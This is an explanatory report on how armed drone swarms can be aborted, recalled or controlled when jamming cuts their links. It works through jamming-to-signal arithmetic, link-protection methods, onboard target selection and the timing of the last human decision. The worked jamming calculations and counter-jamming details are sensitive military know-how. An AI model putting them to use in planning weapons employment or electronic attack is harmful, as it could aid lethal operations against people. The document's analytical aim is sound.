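# Abort, recall and human intervention in armed drone swarms under jamming and lost communications

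## The parts of a swarm attack and the ways to stop it

An armed drone swarm is a group of drones that carry weapons and coordinate with one another in flight. An operator gives the swarm a task by radio, and the drones divide the work among themselves. If the attack turns out to be a mistake, or the situation at the target changes, the operator needs the same radio connection to stop it. Jamming, hills and distance can cut that connection. The drones may then carry on, turn away, land or destroy themselves, depending on what their makers and crews decided before launch.

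Militaries want swarms largely because flying drones one at a time takes so many people. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that three to six people are needed to get a single small attack drone to its target in the war in Ukraine. They include a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer for the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. At that rate, twenty drones would need 60 to 120 people.

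*The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) defines a swarm by the communication and coordination among its members. Many drones attacking at once without these are at most a "proto-swarm". *Drone swarms* (Verbruggen, 2021) applies this test to some well-known cases. The drones over the 2018 Winter Olympics flew a programmed pattern and did not interact. A Turkish attack on a Syrian convoy, which the press called a swarm, used several aircraft under separate remote control. In a December 2020 test in the US military's Golden Horde programme, two weapons did run swarming software, with a set of tactics written in advance, but they bombed the wrong target. Verbruggen found that no true swarm had been used on a battlefield by then. The US company Anduril now advertises drones that hunt in coordinated teams under one operator. The distinction matters for stopping an attack because members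 of a swarm can pass an order to each other, while uncoordinated drones must each receive their own.

### From planning to strike

An attack starts with planning, when a commander chooses the objective and the area, and the crew load each drone with a route, a description of what it may attack and any limits that will apply in flight. A drone that later loses contact can rely only on this information and its own sensors. After launch, the drones fly to the target area, a phase called transit, and then search it with cameras or with receivers that pick up enemy radar. A drone aimed at fixed coordinates, such as those of a fuel depot, skips the search because someone on the ground has already chosen the target.

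Target selection is the step of choosing a particular object or group of objects to hit. On the final approach, the drone turns or dives toward the target, often under terminal guidance, which is onboard steering toward an already chosen target during the last part of the flight. The strike usually destroys the drone along with whatever it hits.

The stage at which people drop out of this sequence varies by weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes several cases. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on airfields deep inside Russia, operators still picked the final target groups on their screens, though the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal. Human pilots flew earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 for most of the mission and had to give up control only for the final dive. Russia's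 V2U reportedly finds, selects and attacks targets with no operator involved, but the evidence on the V2U is thin. CSIS describes it as the closest anyone has come to full onboard autonomy, which nobody has yet fielded, but says in the same paper that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine.

### What the radio signals carry

The operator uses the command link to send the drones routes, target assignments, permission to attack and the order to stop. The drones send back video, positions, battery levels and fault reports, which the operator needs to judge whether to stop the attack. The link can fail in just one direction. An operator who can still transmit but no longer receives video could call off the attack, but would have little information for deciding whether to do so. CSIS treats the link as the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems, most of which need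 it to fly, navigate, identify targets and fire. Electronic warfare, terrain, distance or the curvature of the Earth can cut it. A drone that has received no valid command signal for a set time enters a state that engineers call lost link, and then carries out its default action, the response programmed for that event.

Inter-drone links connect the members of the swarm. They carry positions, so that the drones do not collide, along with sightings of possible targets and messages about which drone will do what. The rest of the traffic depends on how the swarm organises itself. Verbruggen distinguishes four arrangements:

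- a single leader commands every drone;
- orders pass down through several layers of leaders;
- the drones decide together, for example by voting or by bidding for tasks;
- each drone simply reacts to its neighbours, and group behaviour emerges from those reactions.

Swarms without a leader need less contact with the operator and have no single drone whose loss cripples the rest, but their behaviour is harder to predict. The links between drones usually span much shorter distances than the command link, so they may still work when the command link fails. A swarm that has lost contact with its operator can therefore still attack in a coordinated way.

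Satellite navigation is a one-way broadcast. Satellites of the Global Positioning System (GPS) or a similar network transmit time signals, and a receiver on the drone compares signals from at least four of them to calculate its position and the time. These signals carry no orders, so a drone that loses contact with its operator can still calculate its position to within a few metres, and one that loses the satellite signals can still receive orders. Without satellite signals, though, it needs another method, such as matching camera images against a stored map, to tell whether it has crossed a boundary.

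### One-way drones and loitering munitions

A loitering munition is a flying weapon that can wait over an area until a target appears, then dive into the target and explode. Israel's Harpy was already finding and destroying enemy radars this way in the early 1990s. Other one-way drones do little or no waiting. The Shahed-type drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, for example, mostly fly to preset coordinates. CSIS estimates that Russia launched about 5,300 of them in October 2025, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles.

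Some of these attack drones can land and fly again, but the others are not built to return. They carry only enough battery or fuel to reach the target, and many have no landing gear. Flying home would also bring a live warhead toward the people who launched the drone. If the attack is called off, such a drone must circle until its power runs out or come down somewhere else, and either way explosives end up on the ground.

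### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and supervised weapons

Much of the debate over armed drones uses terms from the glossary of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The department first issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the definitions below come from the January 2023 edition. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, so a newer edition may word them differently.

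An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can "select and engage targets" (engage means attack) without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may still find and track candidates, rank the selected targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target on its own. "Fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target with no help after launch, can also qualify as semi-autonomous. A weapon can therefore be semi-autonomous even if no one can call it off after launch, because the classification depends on who chose the target.

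How the directive applies depends largely on the phrase "specific target group", which covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one and still count as attacking a group that a person selected. The difficulty grows with the delay between selection and strike, and it is worst when the drones cannot contact an operator.

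An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon system with an override. It selects and attacks targets without waiting for permission, but its design lets operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before unacceptable damage occurs. If the drone is several kilometres away, the operator needs a working link to see what it is doing, decide whether to intervene, and get an order through in time. If the link is lost, the drone can still select and attack targets, but the operator can't stop it. The glossary requires that operators be able to intervene even when the weapon system fails, and it lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. A drone that can be stopped only over a link that can be jammed is hard to reconcile with that wording.

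How much control a human has over a drone depends on how the military operates it as well as on what the drone can do. Anduril's Altius drones can run a whole mission under human supervision, which specialists call having a human "on the loop". But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive described an operator who decides whether to engage or abort for each target. That puts the human "in the loop" and makes the drone semi-autonomous in practice. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which arrangement was used. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, to attack convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously, but its maker, STM, disputes that.

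### Four ways to stop an attack

An abort stops an attack that is already under way. The most direct method is a live abort order, which the operator sends over the command link. The operator can send it for any reason, including one nobody foresaw before launch. But this method also needs more to go right than the others do, because the order has to arrive and the drones have to accept it and act on it. Some of the researchers Verbruggen cites doubt that operators could reliably abort the mission of a swarm that had begun to behave dangerously, even with communications intact.

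A recall is an order to break off the whole mission and return, hold or land. An abort may leave an armed drone in the air and able to attack another target, whereas a recall determines where it goes next. Like the live abort order, a recall needs a working link when it is sent.

An onboard timer may count from launch or from the last contact with the operator. When it runs out, the drone disarms, lands or destroys itself, depending on its programming. One version is an expiring authorisation, a permission to attack that lapses after a fixed time unless the operator renews it over the link. A timer can stop an attack without any contact with the operator, but it has no information about the target, so it will end a sound attack as readily as a mistaken one.

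A pre-set abort condition is a test that someone sets before launch and the drone carries out in flight. The drone may check, for example, whether it is still inside its permitted area or whether the object ahead still matches the target description. If the test fails, the drone stops the attack. A time limit is technically such a test too, and Directive 3000.09 calls for limits on both time and area. But a timer needs only a clock, while most other conditions depend on cameras, navigation or both. Those conditions let a drone respond to what is in front of it, but only in ways that someone foresaw.

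All four methods are limited by the last abort point, the latest moment at which a stop order can still prevent the strike. It comes before impact by the time the order needs to reach the drone plus the time the drone needs to turn away or disarm. The drone's own checks face a similar deadline, since a drone whose camera detects a school bus half a second before impact probably can't turn away or disarm in time. In a swarm, the last abort point can differ from one drone to the next. It also tends to fall earlier than for a single aircraft because, as Verbruggen notes, swarms can need considerable time to coordinate and settle into a new state after a command.

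### Twenty drones, ten minutes

A hypothetical attack shows how these times relate. Twenty one-way drones set off toward a target 15 km away. They fly at 25 metres a second (90 km an hour), so the flight lasts 10 minutes. The command link fails after six minutes. At minute seven, the operator learns that the attack should stop. A stop order, if it could get through, would take 15 seconds to reach every drone and turn it away.

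| Time after launch | Distance flown | Distance left | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 0 km | 15 km | Launch |
| 6:00 | 9 km | 6 km | The drones lose the command link |
| 7:00 | 10.5 km | 4.5 km | The operator learns that the attack should stop |
| 9:45 | 14.6 km | 0.4 km | Last abort point |
| 10:00 | 15 km | 0 km | Strike |

The operator gets the news two minutes and 45 seconds before the last abort point at 9:45. That would be ample time over a working link, but the link is down, and neither an abort order nor a recall can get through unless contact returns before then. Even if it does, the drones cannot fly back to the launch site if their batteries hold only enough charge for 15 km. In that case they passed the halfway mark, the last point from which they could have returned, at minute five, while the link was still up.

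With communications lost, only the safeguards the crew put on board can stop the attack. A timer helps if it runs out early enough for the drones to turn away or disarm before impact. A pre-set abort condition helps if the drones can detect the reason for stopping. For example, a camera might show civilians walking into the target area, and a suitable test might detect them. The drones can't detect a ceasefire signed a minute ago, because the scene below them looks the same as it did at launch.

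## How jamming cuts the link between operator and swarm

Jamming covers a radio signal with stronger noise on the same frequency, so the receiver can no longer recover the message. Its success depends on the ratio of the jammer's power to the operator's power at the receiver, called the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S).

Radio power spreads out as it travels. In free space, meaning with no ground or obstacles in the way, a receiver twice as far from the transmitter picks up a quarter of the power. *Objective 3.10*, a lesson from an engineering course, applies this rule to both the wanted signal and the jamming, then divides one by the other. The wavelength and the receiver's own antenna affect both signals equally, so they cancel out. For a drone that is receiving orders, this leaves:

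J/S = (jammer power × jammer gain) / (operator power × operator gain) × (operator distance / jammer distance)²

Both distances are measured to the drone. Gain is how strongly an antenna concentrates its power in one direction. Engineers usually give the ratio in decibels (dB), where 0 dB means equal strength, 10 dB means the jamming is ten times stronger, and 20 dB means it is a hundred times stronger.

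### Why the link tends to fail near the target

Suppose the defender in the earlier example has put a jammer at the target, 15 km from the operator. The jammer has the same power and gain as the operator's transmitter, so only the distances matter.

| Time after launch | Distance from operator | Distance from jammer | J/S | In decibels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5:00 | 7.5 km | 7.5 km | 1 | 0 dB |
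| 6:00 (link fails) | 9 km | 6 km | 2.25 | 3.5 dB |
| 7:00 (operator learns of the mistake) | 10.5 km | 4.5 km | 5.4 | 7.4 dB |
| 9:20 | 14 km | 1 km | 196 | 23 dB |
| 9:45 (last abort point) | 14.625 km | 0.375 km | 1,521 | 32 dB |

The ratio climbs slowly at first and then very steeply, because the drones are moving away from the operator's transmitter and toward the jammer. By the last abort point, the jamming is about 1,500 times as strong as the abort signal. Even an operator with a hundred times the jammer's power would move the point of equal strength from 7.5 km to about 13.6 km, still a kilometre short of the last abort point. The link therefore tends to fail in the last part of the flight, when the operator has the best view of the target and the most reason to call off the attack.

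A jamming-to-signal ratio above 1 does not always break the link, since some receivers can pick a message out of much stronger noise. In one exercise in *Objective 3.10*, a missile site's radio works until the jamming is about 17 times as strong as the signal. An aircraft jamming it from 75 km fails because the ratio is only 15, but at 50 km the ratio is 34 and the radio can no longer receive. A drone receiver with the same tolerance would stay in contact until about 12 km in the example, or two minutes longer. The operator who learned of the mistake at minute seven would then have about a minute to send the order.

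The assumption that the jammer sits at the target is often realistic. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes infantry and single vehicles that carry small jammers and switch them on at the sound of a drone. If the jammer is along the route instead, the link may fail there and recover once the drones have passed it.

Obstacles also weaken the link when a drone flies close to the ground. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, flew drones with a Ukrainian team. They used first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's own camera. The pilots were often up to 10 km away, and even without jamming they began to lose contact as a drone descended behind buildings or hills. Some pointed the drone at the target from above and relied on its momentum to carry it the rest of the way.

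The free-space formula also has limits near the ground. *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (Warrington, 2022) uses a model for low antennas in which received power falls with the fourth power of distance. Doubling the operator's distance from the drone then multiplies J/S by 16, compared with 4 in the free-space formula. In the paper's example, a jammer 4 km from the receiver overpowers the signal once the two radios are more than 2.5 km apart. Moving the jammer to 3 km from the receiver reduces that limit to 1.9 km.

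### One direction can fail without the other

According to the textbook *EW 102*, jamming affects receivers, not transmitters. The drone's receiver picks up orders, while a receiver in the ground station, perhaps many kilometres away, picks up video. To block both directions, a jammer has to deliver enough power to both receivers. Warrington therefore describes three states of a link under jamming, in which messages pass both ways, one way only or not at all.

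With the drones 14 km out, orders reach them at 1/196 the strength of the jamming. The ground station is 15 km from the jammer and 14 km from the drones. If the drones' video transmitters also match the jammer's power, the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) at the station is (14/15)², or 0.87, so the video is still slightly stronger than the jamming. The operator could watch a drone dive toward the wrong building and be unable to stop it. In practice, small drones usually transmit with less power than a jammer, and video needs a better connection than a short command does, so the operator often loses the video too. A jammer close to the operator can instead block the video while the drones still receive orders.

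These two failures also affect the drone differently. Jamming the command direction puts a drone into lost link and triggers its default action, even if the video is perfect. If only the video is lost, the drone carries on, and the operator can still stop it but may get no confirmation that the order worked.

### How the swarm's own network splits

Links between drones resist jamming better than the operator's link because they are shorter. If all the powers are equal, two drones 100 m apart and 1 km from the jammer have a jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) of (0.1/1)², or 0.01. Each drone receives its neighbour's signal at 100 times the strength of the jamming, while the operator's signal there is 196 times weaker than the jamming. A powerful jammer can still block the links between drones, but usually only after it has cut off the operator.

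When jamming reaches the links between drones, long links and those whose receivers are closest to the jammer usually fail first. If the failed links include all those joining two parts of the network, the swarm splits into two groups. Each group can still coordinate internally but has no information about what the other is doing, so both may attack the same target.

A split also affects which drones the operator can stop. If eight of the twenty drones fly ahead and twelve follow several kilometres behind, jamming near the target could cut the leading eight off from both the operator and the other twelve. A stop order would then turn back the twelve while the eight went on to attack.

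In 2022, European Security & Defence called the network a significant vulnerability of drone swarms. It also described self-repairing networks, in which other drones take over if a controlling drone is lost. This works well when the controlling drone has crashed, but if jamming splits the network in two, that drone may still be flying in one group when the other group replaces it, and the swarm can end up with two leaders.

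### What drones lose with satellite navigation

Satellite navigation signals are easy to jam because they travel thousands of kilometres and are weak when they arrive. The Hoover Institution notes that much of the fighting in Ukraine has taken place without usable GPS. A related threat, spoofing, feeds the receiver a false position.

A drone that loses satellite navigation can return to base and check boundaries less reliably. It can still estimate its position from its own speed, heading and acceleration, but the errors grow with time. If the estimate drifts by 2 percent of the distance flown, it will be 300 m off after 15 km. The drone could then cross a boundary without detecting it, or call off a valid attack because it wrongly calculates that it is outside the permitted area.

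Drones in a swarm can compare positions, which helps if at least one has a reliable fix. If none does, the whole swarm can be in the wrong place while keeping formation. Matching camera images to a stored map can correct the drift if the ground is visible and resembles the map. The Hoover Institution also describes sensors that locate a drone from small variations in the Earth's magnetic field, but these and the maps they need are still in development. Many cheap drones have no fallback. The FPV drones in Jajcay's account were built without a satellite receiver, compass or inertial navigation, to save money, so they could not have flown home or checked a boundary by themselves.

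### How many drones electronic warfare stops

The most detailed figures come from Jajcay's own records of six months of service in 2024 and 2025. Enemy electronic warfare caused 31 percent of the team's sorties to fail. Another 3 percent or so failed because Ukrainian forces switched on their own jammers without warning, and at least 3 percent more failed because of interference from other drones. Together these make up more than a third of all sorties, not counting missions the team refused because it expected jamming. The figures cover one team flying cheap analogue drones in one sector, and both sides have changed their equipment since.

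The official Ukrainian figure is higher. In Ukrinform's undated report *Over 50% of Russian aerial targets neutralized by EW systems*, Maksym Skoretskyi, head of the Ground Forces' electronic warfare directorate, credits electronic warfare with neutralising more than half of Russia's aerial targets. An older figure, in Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*, comes from the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, and covers a two-month period earlier in the war.

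These percentages measure different things. Jajcay counted piloted drones, most of which crash or miss when the pilot loses contact. Russia's long-range drones mostly fly to preset coordinates, so jamming their navigation matters more than cutting a command link. The effects Skoretskyi describes also include drones missing by a wide margin, and those drones may still explode. None of the figures covers swarms or measures how often an operator wanted to stop an attack and couldn't.

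Loss counts also miss drones that avoid the jamming. Laichter and Moroziuk (2026), in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, report that Russian drones began flying around one Ukrainian unit's position after the unit installed a new system. Such detours use up range. The analyst Thomas Withington told Laichter and Moroziuk that either side's advantage is temporary because the other will find a countermeasure.

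### Ways to protect the link

Frequency hopping is a common defence. The transmitter and receiver jump between frequencies in a sequence that looks random to outsiders. Bluetooth, for example, makes 1,600 jumps a second among 79 frequencies. Only jamming power inside the band the receiver is using interferes with the link, according to the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electromagnetic Attack*, so a jammer that has to cover all 79 frequencies wastes most of its power. In the example, spreading the power this way would cut J/S at 14 km from 196 to about 2.5. A link that would fail at 9 km without hopping would last until almost 14 km, roughly half a minute before the last abort point.

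Spread-spectrum transmission has a similar effect by spreading each message over a wide band. But a stronger jammer can overcome this, and a reactive jammer, which detects a transmission and immediately jams the same frequency, may not need to cover the whole band. Cost is another obstacle. Frequency hopping was still rare on FPV drones when Jajcay wrote, and as many as a dozen teams sometimes competed for a handful of channels.

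A directional antenna concentrates power toward the drones, and a gain of ten strengthens the signal as much as making the transmitter ten times as powerful. But the operator must keep the antenna pointed at the swarm, and a widely spread swarm may not fit inside the beam. A null-steering antenna on the drone turns its least sensitive direction, the null, toward the jammer. This suits a drone flying straight at a jammed target, with the jammer ahead and the operator behind. It works less well for links between drones, because the null also weakens signals from a neighbour in the same direction as the jammer.

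In *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior*, Lourenço and Grilo (2025) simulated four drones with null-steering antennas crossing a flat area while a jammer at a known position interfered with the links between them. The software estimated how much data each link could carry and scored the swarm on both the average link and the weakest one.

The researchers first chose positions and antenna directions with a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate solutions over many generations. It was slow, so they trained faster methods on its solutions. Some imitated the solutions directly, while one used reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and reward. The table gives the results under the strictest rule, which banned collisions throughout the flight.

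| Method | Average link (kilobits per second) | Weakest link (kilobits per second) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 5.9 | 2.6 | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.9 | 1.2 | 0% |
| Imitation: nearest neighbours | 3.2 | 1.3 | 25% |
| Imitation: random forest | 0.4 | 0.2 | 95% |
| Random choice | 0.9 | 0.2 | 86% |

A few kilobits a second is enough for positions and short orders, but not for video. When the simulation allowed collisions, reinforcement learning reached 21 megabits a second, more than 4,000 times its result in the table. This is probably because drones allowed to overlap can shorten their links to almost nothing, so a test that ignores collisions is weak evidence about real flight.

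The study doesn't show how much ordinary antennas would have lost, because all its comparisons involved null-steering antennas. In the first experiment, with stationary drones, the genetic algorithm found antenna directions that in some cases let through more than a thousand times as much data as pointing every null straight at the jammer. In the next, pointing the nulls at the jammer and adjusting only the drones' positions did as well or better, and Lourenço and Grilo used that approach from then on. The simulation also left out altitude, the command link and jammers that move unexpectedly.

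A relay drone hovers between the operator and the swarm and passes messages on, so each signal has less distance to cover. Ideally it flies high enough to have a line of sight over hills. If every transmitter in the example has equal power and links fail at a J/S of 2.25, a relay 9 km out would extend contact to 12.6 km, and a second relay at 12.6 km would extend it to about 14 km. Each added relay has to hover closer to the enemy, who can jam it or shoot it down.

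Satellites can also serve as relays, but a company may control access to them. SpaceX blocked its Starlink satellite internet service for Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February 2026. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, this reduced Russia's ability to strike supply lines at longer ranges. Russian forces have also used mesh networks, in which drones pass on each other's messages, to support long-distance communication.

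Optical links send data on a narrow beam of light, which is much harder to jam or intercept than radio. The beam must be aimed accurately and have a clear path, so cloud, smoke or a sharp turn can break the link. Some drones already carry optical equipment for contact with the ground, but the Hoover Institution says optical links between drones in flight are still at an early stage. It suggests a cheaper arrangement where one expensive drone directs many simple ones that have only optical receivers. The simple drones could receive a stop order but could not confirm it over the same link.

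Some drones avoid radio by unwinding a thin fibre-optic cable as they fly. Commands and video travel along the cable, so jammers cannot block them. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that such drones made up 70 percent of those Ukraine's National Guard used in September 2026, up from about a fifth. Other Ukrainian forces may use far fewer, since the Kyiv Independent describes Ukraine as much less reliant on cable than Russia. The Kyiv Independent also reports that the price of a 50 km spool has risen from about $300 to about $2,500, while a radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350.

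The cable can snag on obstacles, and twenty drones could easily catch on each other's cables if they crossed paths to exchange targets. The cable also makes recall difficult. The operator can send an abort order however strong the jamming is, but Jajcay warns that a drone that doubles back or circles may tangle its cable, and the operator may then lose control. The drone may therefore have to disarm or come down short of the target instead of flying home.

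## Why jamming moves the attack decision on board

If the command link fails 6 km short of the target, the drones can finish the attack only if they can do the operator's remaining work themselves. Matthew Corbett, a US Army officer writing for the Modern War Institute, says nearly all drones still rely on people to fly, navigate, operate the camera and weapon, and steer the final approach. Designers have been moving these jobs on board one at a time. Each job moved on board lets the drones cross a wider zone of jamming, and tends to make the last human decision about the target happen earlier in the attack.

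### Navigating without satellites

A drone that has lost satellite navigation can estimate its position from motion sensors. It can also map the ground as it flies and locate itself on that map, a technique called simultaneous localisation and mapping. With either method, the operator still picks the target and can call off the attack as long as the command link works. Onboard navigation also doesn't affect whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous, because that depends on who selects the target.

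Autonomous navigation changes what happens when the command link fails. Most of today's systems fall out of the sky or drift off course if jamming cuts them off, according to CSIS, and that ends the attack. A drone that can navigate alone keeps going. If its target is a set of coordinates, as with most Shahed-type drones, it can complete the strike without further input, and a human made the decision to attack before launch.

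### Tracking a target the operator has locked

Coordinates are little use against a moving vehicle. Terminal guidance lets the operator lock a target by marking it in the video so that the drone can follow it. On the American Switchblade, the operator taps the target on a tablet, according to AeroVironment's *2025 Product Catalog* (2026). The software then searches each new camera frame for the marked object and steers to keep it in view. The weapon is semi-autonomous because a person has chosen the exact object. Russia's Tyuvik drone works similarly, with operators determining the target and the drone carrying out the strike, according to its developers, whom the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* cites.

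In the twenty-drone example, an operator who locks a target 300 m out has 12 seconds before the drones reach it. A stop order takes 15 seconds to reach every drone and turn it away, so the lock comes three seconds after the last abort point, and even with a perfect link the operator could not call off the whole swarm. A single drone might respond faster. If it needed only three seconds to turn away, the operator would have nine seconds to change the decision. AeroVironment advertises a "wave-off" feature on the Switchblade that lets the operator abort an attack and recommit to it afterwards. An operator who hands over the steering therefore need not lose the ability to abort, provided the link still works.

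Locking the target from further away would leave more time. At 1 km the drone has 40 seconds to fly, 25 of them before the last abort point. But the operator must be able to see the target. If the camera has a 60-degree field of view and an image 1,280 pixels wide, a vehicle 6 m long spans about 22 pixels at 300 m, 7 at 1 km and one at 6 km, where the link fails in the example. A zoom lens would help, but few operators could pick out a particular truck at that range from a cheap drone.

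Terminal guidance on its own therefore suits small zones of jamming, such as the area around a vehicle that carries its own jammer. For the link in the example to last until the drones were 300 m from the target, the jammer could transmit with only about a thousandth of the operator's power. If the jammer is stronger, either a person has to choose the target earlier, while the link still works, or the drone has to choose it after the link is lost.

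### How much terminal guidance improves the hit rate

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* lists navigation over the last stretch of flight among the functions that AI significantly improves. Jajcay's sortie records allow a rough estimate of the possible gain for one team. Jamming and other interference ended about 37 of every 100 sorties. By overcoming interference, terminal guidance could have saved at most those 37, and probably fewer, because some pilots would have lost contact before finding a target to lock onto, and some drones would have reached the target but failed to explode.

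A larger improvement would have to have other causes. Guidance also helps when a drone loses contact behind a building or hill without any jamming, and it may help inexperienced pilots who would otherwise miss. In comparisons with unguided drones, guided drones will look less effective than they are if crews save them for the most heavily jammed targets, and more effective than they are if crews send them against easy targets.

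### Choosing among targets the operator has approved

An operator can approve several targets while the link is up and leave the swarm to divide them. Suppose a reconnaissance drone finds eight parked trucks, and at minute six, just before the link fails, the operator marks all eight for attack. The swarm then decides which drones attack each truck and in what order, and sends spare drones to any truck still standing. This is still semi-autonomous under the US definition, because a person selected the targets and the definition allows a weapon to rank selected targets and time its own attack. Once the link has failed, though, the operator can no longer remove a truck from the set, so a truck remains approved for attack even if a family climbs into it at minute eight.

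Software from the US-based company Swarmer divides work in this way in combat. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a typical Ukrainian deployment of one reconnaissance drone and two bombers, which may carry up to 25 small bombs each. The operator sets a zone to search, marks targets in the reconnaissance drone's video and orders the strike. The drones then use each bomber's distance to the target, battery level and remaining bombs to decide when it should attack. They keep attacking until they detect that the target has been destroyed. According to the summary, one Ukrainian unit has used the software more than 100 times.

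The operator can abort the mission, but can transmit to the swarm only once a minute, to limit the enemy's chances to interfere. The summary does not attribute this figure to the company or to the soldiers who use the software. If abort orders also have to wait for the next transmission, they are delayed by 30 seconds on average and a minute at most. The swarm in the example needs another 15 seconds to react, so the operator may have to decide 75 seconds before the strike, when the drones are still almost 1.9 km away.

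A late order can still be worth sending, because a bomber that has dropped three of its 25 bombs has 22 left. Swarmer's design shows that a swarm can work with very little contact while a person still gives the order to strike. Most of the combat experience is with three drones, however. The software has handled up to 25 in tests, and the company designed it for up to 690.

If commanders expect jamming for most of the route, they can load the approved targets before launch. The human decision is then made ten minutes before impact. The weapon remains semi-autonomous if the list contains particular objects, such as the radar at one airfield and the two launchers beside it. The list in Corbett's article contains types of enemy system in order of importance, with areas where each might be. A drone that attacked from such a list would choose the individual target itself.

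### Searching an area for a class of targets

In an area search, a person decides what kinds of object the drones may attack and where they may look, and the drones find the individual targets. If they attack without a person's further approval, they are autonomous weapons under the US definition. The person may also set how closely an object must match the description. The War Zone's *Drone Warfare’s Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent* points out that two armies with the same drone could set this threshold very differently, and one fighting for survival might accept less certain matches so that its drones attack more often.

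The Swedish company Scaleout has described such a system in unusual detail. In Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), a drone flying at about 20 metres a second runs a small image-recognition model on its own computer. The process has five parts:

- The model finds objects in the video, assigns each to a class and gives it a confidence score.
- The software estimates each object's position. It has the typical dimensions of each vehicle type in memory, so it can work out the distance from how large the vehicle appears. Averaging many frames brings the estimate to within 1 to 2 metres of the true position.
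- A weighted formula ranks the objects by criteria set for the mission, and the drone heads for the one with the highest score. If something with a higher score comes into view, the drone can switch to it without asking anyone.
- If the drone loses sight of the target, it flies to the last known position and keeps looking.
- When the target reappears with enough confidence, the drone steers toward it, correcting its course 30 to 50 times a second.

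People still shape the attack by ranking kinds of vehicle before the flight, through the classes and the weights in the formula, but nobody decides about the particular vehicle that the drone ends up chasing. Because the drone can switch targets, an operator who saw it heading for a launcher before the link failed also couldn't be sure that it would attack that launcher.

News outlets reported in September 2026 on a Swedish test of this technology that took place in January. According to *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (InternetUA, 2026), which relays a TechRadar article, the drone found several objects on a snowy test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People set the mission's limits and pressed a button to start it. The headline of TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target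 and struck it* (Amir, 2026) adds that the drone relied on a "human-drawn map".

A pilot stood by throughout the test with a working link to the drone, and could have intervened but never had to. The test therefore showed a drone selecting and attacking a target without help, but not what would happen if it chose wrongly with the link down.

The accounts of the test also differ. Scaleout's article, published in February, names a different airframe and different targets (a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle), and mentions neither a drawn area nor a weapon release. The company may have been describing another flight at the same event. However, Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* connects the company's target-selection software to ALMA, the BAE Systems drone that InternetUA names. InternetUA reports that BAE's press release on the event left out the strike. All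 the performance figures come from Scaleout, which does not say how many objects the drone missed or misidentified.

### Keeping a person in the search

Drones can search for targets by themselves and still leave the decision to attack to a person. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026), citing The Telegraph, describes a test in Wales in which eight British quadcopters picked their own targets and a human approved the strike. This lets a person decide shortly before the strike and about a specific target, but the approval has to reach the drones near the target, where jamming is usually strongest.

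Corbett suggests a way around this for reconnaissance. A drone that finds a target in a jammed area flies back toward its operator until the link returns, reports the location and receives new orders. The operator can then pass the location to the artillery or send the drone back.

Flying back to regain contact takes time and range. In the example, a drone that found a target 15 km out would have to fly 6 km back and another 6 km to attack. The trip would take eight minutes, in which a truck at 30 km/h could travel 4 km. The drone would also need enough battery for 27 km, but the drones in the example have enough for only 15. Asking a person before attacking is still possible under jamming, but jamming can make it so slow that commanders prefer not to ask.

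### How old the human decision is at impact

The table shows how long before impact a person last made a decision about the target. It also shows how far someone walking at 5 km/h could go in that time, as a rough measure of how much the scene might change. The last row assumes the drones have enough endurance to search for 20 minutes after they arrive.

| Last human decision about the target | Time after launch | Age at impact | Distance walked |
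|---|---|---|---|
| Locks one target 300 m out | 9:48 | 12 seconds | 17 m |
| Locks one target 1 km out | 9:20 | 40 seconds | 56 m |
| Approves several targets just before the link fails | 6:00 | 4 minutes | 333 m |
| Loads a list of targets | 0:00 | 10 minutes | 833 m |
| Sets an area and a class of targets | 0:00 | 30 minutes | 2.5 km |

These ages are minimums, because the commander may have approved the list an hour before launch, using photographs from the day before. The delay matters little when choosing a fuel depot as a target, since the depot will still be there, but it matters a lot for anyone who has since walked up to the fence.

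A drone's own information can be much more recent than the information behind the human decision to attack. A drone that searches with a camera sees a vehicle seconds before it attacks, while one that flies to coordinates from an old photograph may hit an empty field or whatever has since parked there. This is the best military argument for onboard recognition, which can sometimes benefit civilians too. But the camera only helps with things the software can recognise. The software might detect that a truck has moved but be unable to tell that it now belongs to an aid agency.

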